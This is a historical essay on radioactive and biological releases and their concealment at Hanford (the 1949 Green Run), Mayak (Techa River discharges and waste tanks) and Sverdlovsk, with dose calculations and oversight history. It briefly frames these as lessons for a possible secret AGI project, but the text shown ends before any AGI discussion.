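# Accidents and concealment in secret state weapons programs: Hanford, Kyshtym, Sverdlovsk and the case of a secret AGI project

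## Secret weapons plants and the hazards they handled

The United States and the Soviet Union built their Cold War arsenals at secret plants that handled plutonium, radioactive waste and, in some Soviet facilities, disease agents. Dangerous material from three of these plants reached people living nearby, and the governments responsible hid the releases for years. One release was deliberate, and the other two were accidents.

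The deliberate release took place at Hanford, a plutonium plant in the desert of Washington State. On the night of 2 December 1949, its operators sent a large quantity of radioactive iodine up a chimney so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. According to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*, nobody told the residents. The experiment's name became public only in 1986.

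On 29 September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, the first Soviet plutonium plant, in the southern Urals. The accident is usually called the Kyshtym disaster, after a town about ten kilometres away. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the authorities evacuated and demolished more than 20 villages without officially stating why.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military biological facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, abandoned that explanation in 1992.

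The three cases are relevant to any state program that builds something dangerous in secret. People now discuss the possibility of such a program for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

### How a plutonium works runs

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so weapons plants have to make it from uranium. Other plants shipped uranium metal to Hanford, where workers made it into rods about 22 centimetres long and sealed them in aluminium. The finished rods were called slugs. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford* says that the first full-scale reactor there held more than 60,000 slugs, in 2,004 tubes that ran through a huge block of graphite. In a running reactor, some uranium atoms split and release neutrons. Other uranium atoms absorb these neutrons and turn into plutonium within days. Hanford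 needed about 1.8 tonnes of uranium for every 450 grams of plutonium.

The split atoms leave behind fragments called fission products, which are intensely radioactive and pose most of the danger to neighbours. Every four to six weeks, workers pushed 10 to 20 percent of the slugs out of the back of the reactor into a pool of water, where they normally sat for two or three months. During this wait, called the cooling time, the slugs lose heat and, more importantly for people downwind, the short-lived fission products decay before anyone opens the metal.

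A train then took the slugs to a reprocessing plant, where chemicals dissolved them and more than a dozen further steps separated out the plutonium. This left high-level waste, a liquid so radioactive that it heated itself. Hanford's managers piped it into underground tanks and put off deciding what to do with it until after the war.

### Curies, half-lives and doses

A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second, roughly the activity of a gram of radium. The half-life of a radioactive substance is the time in which half of its atoms decay. If a substance has half-life $T$, the fraction left after time $t$ is

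$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T}$$

Iodine-131, a fission product, has a half-life of about eight days, so the amount a reprocessing plant can release depends heavily on how long the fuel cools first. Gephart (2010), in *A short history of waste management at the Hanford Site*, traces how that cooling time changed with the demand for plutonium. The figures for 1949 come from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994. The percentages below follow from the decay formula.

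| Cooling time | Iodine-131 left | When Hanford used it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 25% | The Green Run |
| Under 21 days | Over 16% | Possibly some fuel in 1945 |
| 30 to 60 days | 7% to 0.6% | At times of pressure for more plutonium |
| 60 to 65 days | 0.6% to 0.4% | The original plan |
| 90 to 100 days | 0.04% to 0.02% | Common practice by 1949 |
| 200 to 250 days | Almost none | Late 1950s to early 1960s |

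Fuel that has cooled for 16 days holds about 600 times as much iodine-131 as fuel that has cooled for 90 days. A manager who needed plutonium sooner could shorten the wait, but doing so exposed people outside the plant to more iodine-131.

Dose is the amount of radiation a body receives, as distinct from the radioactivity of the source, which is measured in curies. A rad is a hundredth of a joule of radiation energy absorbed by each kilogram of tissue, and 100 rad make one gray, the modern unit. A rem is a rad adjusted for how much damage the type of radiation does. Gephart puts the average dose from natural sources at about 300 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year.

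### Where the radioactivity got out

Curies alone are a poor guide to the harm from Hanford's releases. By Gephart's figures, its reactors and reprocessing plants released 32 million curies into the air over the decades. Nearly all of this was argon-41 and krypton-85, gases that do not accumulate in the body. The argon and other reactor gases gave people nearby an extra 2 to 4 millirem a year, about 1 percent of their natural background dose. Iodine-131 made up only 740,000 curies of the total but accounted for 99 percent of the public's dose from the reprocessing plants' airborne releases.

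When acid dissolves a fuel slug, most fission products stay in the liquid, but iodine bubbles out as a gas and goes up the stack. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and people drink the milk. The body uses radioactive iodine to make thyroid hormone just as it uses ordinary iodine, so the dose concentrates in the thyroid, which weighs a few grams in a small child. Gephart gives thyroid doses of 10 to 150 rad for adults at the most exposed locations and 54 to 870 rad for children. In 1949, Hanford's safety staff did not know that people could be exposed through milk.

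They did know that iodine was their most urgent problem. According to ACHRE, they responded by cooling the fuel longer, timing releases to the weather and, from 1948, using scrubbers and filters on the exhaust. Most of the iodine had already escaped by then. Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of it during routine plutonium production between 1944 and 1947, compared with roughly 8,000 in the Green Run, a deliberate experiment. ACHRE found that routine operations often put the public at far greater risk than deliberate releases did.

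Hanford released more curies into water than into air. Its first eight reactors drew cooling water from the Columbia River, passed it once through the core and returned it to the river. By 1971 the returned water had carried a total of about 110 million curies. Nearly two-thirds of that was manganese-56, which has a half-life of 2.6 hours and mostly decayed before it reached any town. A typical nearby resident may have received an extra 1 to 5 millirem a year in the peak period. The figure was 50 to 130 millirem for someone who ate a lot of river fish, and some Native Americans, who ate even more fish, may have received ten times that.

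The waste tanks posed a slower threat. Wartime shortages ruled out stainless steel, so Hanford built its tanks of carbon steel and added sodium hydroxide to the acid waste to keep it from corroding them. Of the 149 tanks with a single steel shell, 67 have leaked or probably leaked. Operators also deliberately poured nearly 500,000 cubic metres of tank waste into the ground between 1946 and 1958. High-level waste generates heat, so some tanks need constant cooling, and at Mayak the cooling failed.

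Strontium-90, another fission product, was the main long-term worry around Mayak. Its half-life is about 29 years, so it barely decays in a few months. It behaves like calcium in the body and lodges in bone, where it irradiates the marrow. Strontium-90 and its decay product made up only 5.4 percent of the radioactivity scattered by the 1957 explosion, but strontium-90 delivered more than 97 percent of the internal dose to bone marrow. People took in strontium through water as well as food. *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* describes how drinking water exposed people far down the Techa River, into which Mayak had been discharging waste since 1949.

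### Two ways to catch anthrax

Anthrax is a disease of livestock and other animals that people can also catch. It is caused by a soil bacterium, *Bacillus anthracis*, which survives as a dormant spore. The illness does not pass from person to person. According to the *Clinical Overview of Anthrax* from the CDC, the US public health agency, the course of the illness depends on how the spores enter the body.

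Eating undercooked meat from an infected animal can cause gastrointestinal anthrax, which affects the throat, stomach or intestines and usually develops within one to seven days. More than half of patients die without treatment, and about 40 percent die even with it. Butchering or handling the animal more often causes the skin form, which kills up to 20 percent of untreated patients but almost nobody who gets the right antibiotics.

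Inhalation anthrax starts mainly in the lymph nodes of the chest and goes on to cause shock and severe breathing trouble. It is almost always fatal without treatment, and only about 55 percent of patients survive even with aggressive care. Illness usually begins within a week of exposure but can take up to two months, so people who have breathed in spores can take antibiotics before they fall ill. The CDC advises up to 60 days of antibiotics, but doctors can only offer them if they know about the release. Similarly, families who learn of an iodine-131 release can protect themselves by not drinking local milk for a few weeks, but both measures come too late if the release is concealed for two months.

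### Who oversaw safety

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved the American bomb plants from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body of five members. The act made the commission the owner of every plant able to produce a bomb's worth of material and directed it to produce that material in amounts that the president set at least once a year. It also let the commission set whatever safety rules it "may deem necessary or desirable". Contractors such as General Electric, which ran Hanford after the war, had to follow those rules and admit the commission's inspectors. Under this system of self-regulation, the body that had to meet the production targets also set and enforced its own safety rules.

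Congress retained a check on the commission, which had to keep an eighteen-member joint committee "fully and currently informed". The public had no comparable check. The act classed all data on making weapons or plutonium as "restricted data" unless the commission cleared it for publication, and disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States carried a maximum penalty of death.

The AEC made real progress on safety without outside pressure. ACHRE reports that the commission reviewed safety at its plants soon after taking over in 1947, that its advisers rejected wartime levels of risk, and that by 1949 Hanford's daily iodine emissions had fallen a thousandfold from their wartime peak. But no outside body could hold the commission to its new standard, and in December 1949 the AEC set that standard aside for one night.

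The Department of Energy inherited the weapons plants from the AEC and, like the AEC, regulated their safety itself. *Better Oversight Needed For Safety And Health Activities At DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1982), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that the plants were exempt from regulation by the outside agencies that oversaw civilian reactors and workplace safety. At some sites, the safety staff reported to the officials responsible for production. The department pointed to its accident record, which GAO agreed was as good as most industries' or better. GAO thought the AEC's arrangement had been somewhat better, because its safety group had reported directly to the general manager. It also judged that an outside regulator would be the surest way to make oversight independent, but did not recommend one, partly because the plants were classified.

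Managers at the plants practised compartmentalization, which limits each person's knowledge to what their task requires. Gephart reproduces a 1954 billboard warning Hanford workers not to discuss their jobs with anyone who had no need to know. Secrecy could override basic precautions. During the war, the contractor, Du Pont, proposed a practice evacuation of the Hanford camp, but General Leslie Groves, who commanded the bomb project, refused, saying a drill would wreck security.

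Some of this secrecy had a military purpose, because a plutonium plant's releases indicate how much plutonium it makes. In 1954, when Hanford's manager warned that parts of the Columbia might have to close to fishing, officials worried that figures on river contamination would reveal the plant's output. They also worried about public relations, and ACHRE found that both concerns lay behind the decision to publish no figures and no warning about the fish. Mark Goodman, who studied the deliberate releases, found that the AEC's insurance branch had a formal role in declassification, to protect the agency and its officials from lawsuits.

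The Soviet system had fewer checks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom)*, the First Main Directorate was in charge of developing, producing and testing nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1953, followed by the blandly named Ministry of Medium Machine-Building until 1986. Their workers lived in closed cities. The Nuclear Museum explains that each city took the name of a nearby town plus a post-box number. The city where Mayak's workers lived was called Chelyabinsk-40 and Chelyabinsk-65 at different times, and is now Ozyorsk.

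The fast pace of work exposed those workers to high doses of radiation. Mayak started its first reactor in June 1948, and *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* reports that the average worker's external dose was around 200 milligray (20 rad) a year or higher until 1953. People outside the plant had little means of finding out what they were exposed to, because before the 1957 explosion the only laboratory in the Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk regions that measured radioactivity in food belonged to Mayak.

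The military biological program was even more closed. The Soviet Ministry of Defence ran the Sverdlovsk facility, and no public regulator could supervise its weapons work because the country officially had no biological weapons program.

### The 1972 convention

By 1979 that work was also illegal under the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, with the Soviet Union among its parties. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to the UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling them and required states to destroy any they had. It still allowed work with dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as vaccines, so holding anthrax in a military laboratory did not by itself prove a violation.

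The convention had no inspection system. A state that suspected another of violating it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* counts the lack of formal verification among the treaty's main weaknesses and lists the Soviet program among its notable violations. If Soviet officials had admitted in 1979 that spores had escaped from a military site, they would have invited questions about what the site was doing with them.

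## The Green Run at Hanford, 1949

By December 1949, Hanford had been releasing iodine-131 into the air for five years, most of it in 1945. Heeb (1993) calculated the amounts in *Iodine-131 Releases From the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947*, using plant records to follow each batch of fuel from the reactor to the tank where workers dissolved it in acid.

| Period | Iodine-131 released (curies) | Average per day (curies) |
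|---|---|---|
| December 1944 | 2,100 | 70 |
| 1945 | 555,000 | 1,500 |
| 1946 | 96,000 | 260 |
| 1947 | 32,000 | 90 |

Heeb ran the calculation 100 times to allow for gaps in the records. The total averaged 685,000 curies and ranged from 616,000 to 775,000.

The war explains only part of this. Japan surrendered in August 1945, and Hanford's two highest monthly releases followed, 89,000 curies in September and 92,000 in October. About half of the 1945 total escaped from September onwards. Releases fell as operators let the fuel cool for longer. In December 1947 the plants released 261 curies, about 1/350 of the amount released in October 1945.

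In 1943, before Hanford opened, researchers at the bomb program's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago warned that iodine-131 would concentrate in the thyroid, according to Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*, a guide to papers from a lawsuit over the releases. The wartime limit was one rad a day. Hanford's scientists recommended cooling the fuel for 54 to 62 days. Waiting 54 days instead of 30, the shortest storage time that Heeb mentions, would have cut the release to about an eighth.

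### What Parker's staff measured

Herbert Parker led radiation protection at Hanford, in a department called the Health Instrument Divisions. One of his staff, the chemical engineer Jack Healy, described the work in a 1994 interview, published as the Department of Energy's *Oral History of John W. Healy* (1995). When Healy arrived in the autumn of 1944, he and one colleague were the entire crew surveying the land around the plant.

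A meteorologist, Phil Church, had released smoke near the reprocessing plants to see how quickly the air diluted it, and Hanford used his results to decide when to dissolve fuel. Church wanted Healy to check the method by measuring the real gases. Healy agreed that this mattered but told Church that two people with inadequate instruments could not do it. The next day Healy learned that he had a new job in a special studies group.

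Parker's staff began measuring iodine on vegetation in about 1946. They packed cut leaves onto a small glass dish and slid it into a radiation counter. The method was crude but gave fairly consistent results. Healy thought they had a good system by 1947, but by then about 95 percent of the iodine listed in Heeb's table had escaped.

Livestock were harder to check without alarming their owners. ACHRE quotes the recollections of Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist whom two security agents took to farms near the Yakima River in 1946. They introduced him as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture and said he was testing a new instrument for judging an animal's "health and vigor". Herde held the probe over each thyroid while the farmer looked elsewhere. Every farmer cooperated, and none learned what the instrument measured. Herde later wrote that news of a regional iodine problem would have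 had a "tremendous public relations impact", and that other radioactive substances in the animals might have had military significance.

Parker worried more about grazing animals than about people, because iodine settled heavily on grass and animals could eat large amounts of it. Hanford's biologists fed iodine to sheep to find out how much would harm them. Healy came to think that this work had misled everyone. The staff knew that animals ate the iodine, but they studied the harm to the animals and overlooked the iodine that people could get from milk.

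Even so, officials had become much stricter about stack gases by the end of the decade. In 1948 the AEC set up a Stack Gas Working Group, whose chair wrote that the risks were so uncertain that "no limit short of zero" was satisfactory for the time being.

### Why the Air Force wanted a release

The Air Force had been responsible since 1947 for detecting Soviet nuclear tests from a distance. It used aircraft to sample the air for radioactive debris, and in early September 1949 they picked up traces of the first Soviet bomb, which had exploded on 29 August.

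Healy found the same debris by accident. He had put an air filter on nearby Rattlesnake Mountain to see how contamination varied with height, and the radioactivity on it was fading in the way that bomb debris does, roughly in proportion to

$$t^{-1.2}$$

where $t$ is the time since the explosion. On this rule, debris seven times as old is about a tenth as radioactive. Healy worked backwards along the curve and dated the explosion to within three or four hours. He then asked Parker whether someone was supposed to notify him of bomb blasts. Air Force specialists arrived that night, and by the following evening they had taken all his samples and data.

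The Air Force now knew that the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but it had no good way to tell how much plutonium the country was making. Reprocessing plants release radioactive gases, so in principle an aircrew could find a plant and estimate its output. The Air Force had already tried this in late 1948 and early 1949, with 20 flights at Oak Ridge, the bomb program's site in Tennessee, and three at Hanford. The crews detected radioactive material up to 15 miles (24 kilometres) from Oak Ridge but only two miles (3 kilometres) from Hanford, where the new emission controls were working.

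Those results led to the idea of switching the controls off. The Oak Ridge laboratory's report on the flights recommended repeating the Hanford test with the filters disconnected, according to Nuclear Monitor's *New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992), an article in an anti-nuclear campaign group's newsletter. The report, which the Air Force declassified in 1992, was written in April 1949, four months before the Soviet explosion, so the Soviet bomb may have made the test more urgent but did not inspire it.

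According to Nuclear Monitor, the Army had already deliberately released several hundred curies of iodine-131 at Hanford in December 1944, during the first reprocessing run, to find out how far the wind would carry it and whether instruments could detect it. Carl Gamertsfelder, a senior member of Parker's staff, said that this fuel had cooled for only about half the normal time. The detailed records have disappeared. But Healy knew of no deliberate release except the Green Run.

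While the Air Force was planning its test, the AEC was deciding how much to tell the public about radioactive waste. It had drafted a pamphlet in 1948, but the Defense Department objected that describing Hanford's emission controls might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. On 7 October 1949 the AEC decided to publish the pamphlet anyway, without specific numbers, to calm "possible latent hysteria". Eighteen days later, representatives of the AEC, the Air Force and General Electric met at Hanford and agreed to release enough radioactive material for aircraft to track.

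### The night of 2 December

Healy prepared Hanford's plans after Parker told him the test would go ahead. The Air Force brought its own monitoring program and a C-47 transport plane full of instruments. The planners wanted a temperature inversion, in which warmer air lies over cooler air, to hold the gases in a layer above the ground. They also wanted a west or southwest wind of less than 15 miles an hour, with no rain, fog or low cloud. Any of the plume that reached the ground was to be heavily diluted by then. They chose these conditions mainly for the aircraft, but ACHRE notes that they were close to Hanford's usual rules for protecting the area around the plant.

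Bad weather forced several postponements. On the evening of 2 December a meteorologist, Don Jenne, produced a reasonable forecast, and Healy telephoned the plant to start. Most of the times below come from the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project's *Source Term Subcommittee*, and the account of the change of wind comes from Healy's interview.

- **16 November, 3 a.m.:** Operators shut down F Reactor. They pushed fuel out the next day and set aside about 1,000 slugs, or two tons, for the test.
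- **1 December:** Workers loaded the slugs into a clean dissolving tank. Early the next morning they dissolved the aluminium jackets.
- **2 December, 8 p.m.:** They began dissolving the uranium, with the exhaust bypassing the filters. Iodine started to come out about 50 minutes later.
- **About 10:30 p.m.:** The release of xenon-133, another radioactive gas, reached its peak.
- **3 December, about 2 a.m.:** The wind dropped to a dead calm and then reversed.
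- **About 4 a.m.:** The iodine release reached its midpoint.
- **About noon:** The iodine release ended.

Healy remembered giving the order at about ten o'clock, two hours after the recorded start, but he warned his interviewers that his memory was fallible.

At first the wind blew north, over land with few people. After it reversed, it blew down the river towards Richland, Pasco and Kennewick, the three towns nearest the plant. Xenon escapes from dissolving fuel earlier than iodine, so by 2 a.m. the xenon peak had passed but more than half of the iodine had yet to be released. Healy tried to get the Air Force's Lieutenant Harlen out of bed to send the plane up, but Harlen said he would wait until morning. The plume then stayed over the area for several days until a storm front carried it to the north-northeast.

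### How much iodine escaped

Two decisions made the release large. The first was to use fuel that had cooled for about 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more. With a half-life of 8.04 days, the missing 74 days left about 600 times as much iodine-131 in the fuel:

$$2^{74/8.04} \approx 590$$

The second decision was to leave the scrubbers off. They normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust, so bypassing them raised the release another tenfold. Together the two changes multiplied the release by nearly 6,000. If Hanford had processed the same two tons of fuel in its usual way, between one and two curies would have escaped instead of thousands.

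Nobody knows exactly how much iodine was released, because the sampler failed. A pump drew gas from the stack through a solution that should have absorbed the iodine, but the readings were about a hundred times lower than expected. Healy's team later found that the iodine had collected in water at a sag in the sampling line. Jenne and Healy used that water to calculate a release of 7,780 curies in their classified 1950 report on the test. Another Hanford report from that year gave an estimate of 4,000 curies.

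Maurice Robkin, a nuclear engineer who chaired the subcommittee, tried a different method in 1992. He started from the xenon-133, which the team had managed to measure. After correcting the calibration of their instrument, he put the xenon release at 16,000 curies. The fuel held about 0.8 curies of iodine-131 for every curie of xenon-133, and he took it that 85 percent of the iodine left the stack:

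$$16{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 0.85 \approx 11{,}000 \text{ curies}$$

A document found later lowered this to about 9,000 curies, with a 5 percent chance that the true figure lies outside the range from 3,600 to 14,400. All the earlier estimates fall inside that range, as does ACHRE's rounded figure of 8,000.

On that figure, the Green Run released about 1.2 percent as much iodine as routine production did from 1944 to 1947. In October 1945, Hanford released that much every three days. But the Green Run took only about 15 hours, and ACHRE thinks it was almost certainly Hanford's largest single-day release, including the war years.

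The release was also larger than Healy had planned. He had expected 3,000 to 4,000 curies from fuel that had cooled for 20 days, and he did not know that the plant had loaded fuel that had cooled for only 16. Four days less cooling leaves about 40 percent more iodine, which would raise his forecast to between 4,200 and 5,600 curies. That is still well below most later estimates, so unless the true release was near the bottom of Robkin's range, the mix-up explains only part of the difference.

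### Contamination and the staff's reaction

Hanford's staff collected plants, animals and water around the site. The most contaminated vegetation samples had 400 times the concentration of iodine that Hanford then considered safe for livestock as a permanent level. Some animal thyroids reached about 80 times the corresponding limit. These levels were temporary because half of the iodine decayed every eight days. According to the National Park Service, the contamination reached vegetation as far north as Kettle Falls, near the Canadian border, and as far south as Klamath Falls, near California.

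The contamination also spoiled part of the experiment. Iodine settled on the monitoring and laboratory equipment, and the staff struggled to tell radioactivity in the environment from radioactivity on their instruments. They lost a weather balloon, and several air pumps failed. The plane still detected the gases more than 100 miles from the stack, and Jenne and Healy estimated that in good weather it could have detected them up to ten times farther away.

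Workers at the plant picked up iodine on their shoes and set off the radiation alarms whenever they came indoors. Managers telephoned Parker to complain, and Healy could not return to his office for two weeks. Healy later calculated that the Green Run had contaminated about twice as much area as the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in England, with a fifth as much iodine.

In his report for that month, Parker called the risk to personnel "negligible", but wrote that the radioactivity had come close to significant levels and had spread differently from the forecast. He added that his department "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests". There is no record that he objected beforehand, and Healy did not remember him doing so.

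Healy offered two explanations for the lack of resistance. First, Hanford had already released so much iodine that a few thousand curies more did not seem alarming, even though he remembered the earlier total as only 100,000 to 200,000 curies, less than a third of Heeb's figure. Second, Parker did not know that iodine passed from grass to cows and then to children through milk. Healy was sure that Parker would have fought the test if he had known. Healy also blamed himself, and said the Green Run would never have taken place if he had been less ignorant.

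ACHRE agreed that the planners could not have allowed for a danger they did not know about, and called it fortunate that the risks were not higher. It estimated that the release would cause 0.04 fatal cancers among 30,000 exposed people, so most likely nobody died. But the committee still faulted the test by the standards of the time. The Green Run broke the safety practices that Hanford followed in 1949, and even those it had followed during the war, and ACHRE pointed out that the planners already had guidelines for judging the risk.

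Participants disagreed about who was responsible for going ahead in poor weather. Healy said that the decision was his and that the Air Force put no pressure on him. According to Gizmodo, a technology news site, Gamertsfelder said that the staff had known what the weather was and had not wanted the release that night. Healy spoke 45 years after the event and admitted that Gamertsfelder had once corrected his memory on another matter, so his account cannot settle the question. But he was accepting the blame, which gives his account some credibility.

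Even if nobody pressed him, Healy was working to a deadline. The fuel lost about 8 percent of its iodine every day, and after the postponements he worried that too little would soon be left for the test. But counting from the reactor's shutdown, the fuel would not have been 20 days old until 6 December. He could have waited about three more days for better weather and still had as much iodine as he had planned for.

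### What residents were told

Residents did not learn of the release until 36 years later. Lynne Stembridge, who ran the Hanford Education Action League, a local campaign group, told ACHRE in 1994 that nobody had warned people downwind, obtained their informed consent or advised them how to protect themselves or their children.

ACHRE thought the Air Force had good reason to hide the purpose of the test, because the Soviet Union could have taken countermeasures if it had known how the United States was looking for its plants. But hiding the purpose of a release does not always require hiding the release. The government kept the designs of its atomic bombs secret but often gave the public notice of bomb tests. A similar notice at Hanford would have let people stay indoors, close their windows, change what they ate or leave. The committee said it was not equipped to judge whether the Air Force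 could have given one safely.

A warning in 1949 would probably have left out the most useful advice, which was to avoid fresh milk, because Hanford's own experts did not yet know that milk was a danger. But secrecy still mattered after the night of the release. Healy thought specialists recognised the danger of milk only after Windscale, while ACHRE dates the discovery to shortly after the Green Run. In either case, the people who had drunk the milk did not learn that they had been exposed until the Department of Energy made Hanford's early records public in 1986.

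### The motive

The records leave little doubt that the Green Run was an intelligence experiment. A planning memorandum describes the detection of stack gases as "of great importance to the intelligence requirements of the country". ACHRE found no evidence that anyone released radioactive material to study its effects on people living nearby.

The reason for using such fresh fuel is less certain. According to Gizmodo, Gamertsfelder told the *Spokane Chronicle* that the order came from the military. He said officers assumed the Soviet Union was rushing to build bombs and dissolving its fuel early, and wanted to practise on a plume like the one a Soviet plant would produce. This fits the choice of fuel, but it is one man's recollection. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that the Air Force needed a stronger source because the earlier flights at Hanford had found almost nothing.

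ACHRE also could not establish what the flights were for. A plutonium plant releases too little radioactivity for a plane to detect from outside Soviet airspace, and entering that airspace would have been dangerous. The planners may have overestimated what aircraft could do or been testing equipment for detecting bomb explosions. Jenne and Healy's report deals mainly with measurements on the ground, of a kind that agents could have made inside the Soviet Union.

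It is also unclear who approved the test. Healy believed that the decision came from the top and probably passed through the AEC, General Electric and the Pentagon, but he did not know. The government released the story gradually. In 1989, three years after the Green Run became public, The Washington Post still described it as an experiment "conducted for unknown reasons". In 1992 the Air Force declassified most of the report on the earlier flights, but Nuclear Monitor inferred from the deletions that the names of those who had directed the flights were still being withheld. When Healy gave his interview in 1994, part of his own report was still classified, and he had not seen it since he wrote it.

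The test appears to have had little intelligence value. ACHRE searched the classified histories of the Air Force's atomic intelligence work and found no mention of the Green Run. A 1952 AEC report on methods of atomic intelligence mentions it only in a list of occasions when staff had used a particular instrument. The report's advice on how to detect a plutonium plant relied instead on the surveys that Hanford's staff had made during normal operations.

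## Waste dumping and the tank explosion at Mayak, 1949 to 1957

The Soviet Union built Mayak in a race to match the American bomb, and apparently modelled it on Hanford. Work on the closed city began in November 1945. According to *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993), some 70,000 prisoners from 12 labour camps reportedly built the complex. According to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009), Mayak produced its first plutonium concentrate in February 1949, eight months after its first reactor started. The concentrate was converted into weapons-grade plutonium that August, the month of the first Soviet bomb test.

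Mayak adopted general safety rules in 1948, but its workers still received much higher doses than Hanford's. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that their average dose was higher even than that of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors, and attributes this to poor knowledge of the materials. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, a study of 22,377 workers, reports an average gamma dose of 43 rad and 43 people with acute radiation sickness. Some workers accumulated as much as 1,000 rad over the years, a dose that would be fatal if received all at once. Workers had no respirators to keep out plutonium dust until 1958.

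### The Techa River

From January 1949, Mayak also discharged liquid waste from reprocessing into the Techa River, on the principle that the water would dilute it. The environmental group Bellona (1997) puts the volume at 76 million cubic metres.

Much of the radioactivity in the Techa River got there by accident. *Сравнительный анализ медико-дозиметрических последствий* (Akleyev 2020), a study from the Urals radiation medicine centre in Chelyabinsk, compares the river's contamination with the 1957 explosion. Routine discharges rose sharply in September 1950. In the summer and autumn of 1951, high-level waste leaked uncontrolled from Mayak's storage tanks, and the leaks peaked between 8 and 12 October. More than 60 percent of all the strontium-90 and caesium-137 that entered the river arrived in October 1951. On 28 October Mayak switched its main discharges to a lake.

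*Reevaluation of Waterborne Releases of Radioactive Materials from the Mayak Production Association* (Degteva, Shagina and colleagues, 2012) puts the total at about 3.1 million curies, compared with 2.75 million in earlier accounts, and attributes roughly half of the new total to the accidents of late 1951. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because reliable measurements of the river water begin only in July 1951, two and a half years after the dumping started (Vorobiova, Degteva and colleagues, 1999).

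Hanford put about 35 times as many curies into the Columbia as Mayak put into the Techa, yet a typical resident along the Columbia received only a few millirem a year. In Metlino, a village of 1,200 people seven kilometres below Mayak's outlet, the average dose was about 140 rem. Mayak's waste contained far more long-lived material than Hanford's cooling water, and many of the 28,000 people in the riverside villages drank from the Techa because they had few wells and the well water tasted worse. They also watered their cattle and vegetables from the river, fished in it and washed in it.

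In the summer of 1951, a survey measured up to 5 roentgens an hour on the riverbank at Metlino. (For gamma rays, a roentgen corresponds to roughly one rad.) Four hours at that rate would have given a villager about as much radiation as Mayak's average worker received in a year. Radiation in household plots near the water was 3.5 roentgens an hour. At that rate, a person would have reached Metlino's average dose in 40 hours, so few people can have spent long in the worst spots. Radiation on the village streets was at ordinary background levels.

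Officials therefore knew about the danger before the largest leaks in October. But according to Cochran and colleagues, nobody warned any of the 124,000 people living along the Techa and the rivers it flows into.

The authorities were slow to protect people living along the river. In 1953 they began putting up barbed wire along the banks where the river passed through villages. Akleyev writes that they banned drinking from the river three or four years after the discharges began, though Standring and colleagues date the first restrictions on the upper river to 1951. Workers did not finish the new wells and water pipes until six or seven years after the ban, so people had to keep using some river water. The authorities moved more than 7,000 people out of 19 villages, mostly between 1954 and 1960, but by then the villagers had received most of their dose.

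Secrecy made the restrictions less effective. People kept fishing, swimming, cutting hay on the flood plain and keeping geese on the water. According to Akleyev, one of the main reasons was that officials gave no information about the contamination for a long time. Villagers also had too little clean land and found it hard to give up a way of life that depended on the river, so an explanation alone would not have been enough. But without one, they could not weigh the ban against their need for water and pasture.

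### Lake Karachay

Lake Karachay, which replaced the Techa River as Mayak's dumping site, covered 45 hectares, was two to three metres deep and had no surface outlet. By 1990 it held 120 million curies of long-lived isotopes, nearly 40 times the total Mayak had discharged into the river. Radiation near the discharge point could give a lethal dose within an hour.

The lake kept most of this waste away from people, but contaminated water seeped two to three kilometres through the ground. In the spring of 1967, after part of the lake had dried out, wind carried dust containing about 600 curies of radioactivity as far as 75 kilometres, across 63 settlements with 41,500 people. The 4,800 living closest received an average external dose of about 1.3 rem, around one hundredth of the average dose in Metlino.

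### The storage tanks

In 1953 Mayak opened a new underground store for its most radioactive waste, partly for safety. Managers also wanted to recover plutonium that the crude separation process had left in the waste, according to a passage from James Mahaffey's book *Atomic Accidents* quoted in Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). The waste cooled in the tanks for about a year, then workers treated it again to extract more plutonium and uranium.

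The store was a concrete trench with walls 1.5 metres thick and a stainless steel lining. It had room for 20 steel tanks of 300 cubic metres each, set 8.2 metres deep. Water flowing between each tank and the trench wall carried away the heat of radioactive decay.

Once the tanks contained waste, nobody could reach the equipment around them. The design left no way to repair a broken heat exchanger. Some monitoring instruments failed, and the radiation in the trench was too strong for anyone to fix them.

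The cooling then deteriorated, according to Cochran and colleagues. As water evaporated from the waste, the tanks grew lighter and rose in the water around them. This broke the seals on the waste pipes, and waste leaked into the cooling water. The plant had to clean that water in the same section that processed the waste. The section lacked the capacity, so managers cooled the tanks only from time to time.

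According to Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, operators shut off one tank's heat exchanger in 1956 because of a fault, leaving the tank with no cooling. Specialists at the plant wrongly calculated that the waste would remain stable without cooling, so nobody tried to restore the cooling for more than a year.

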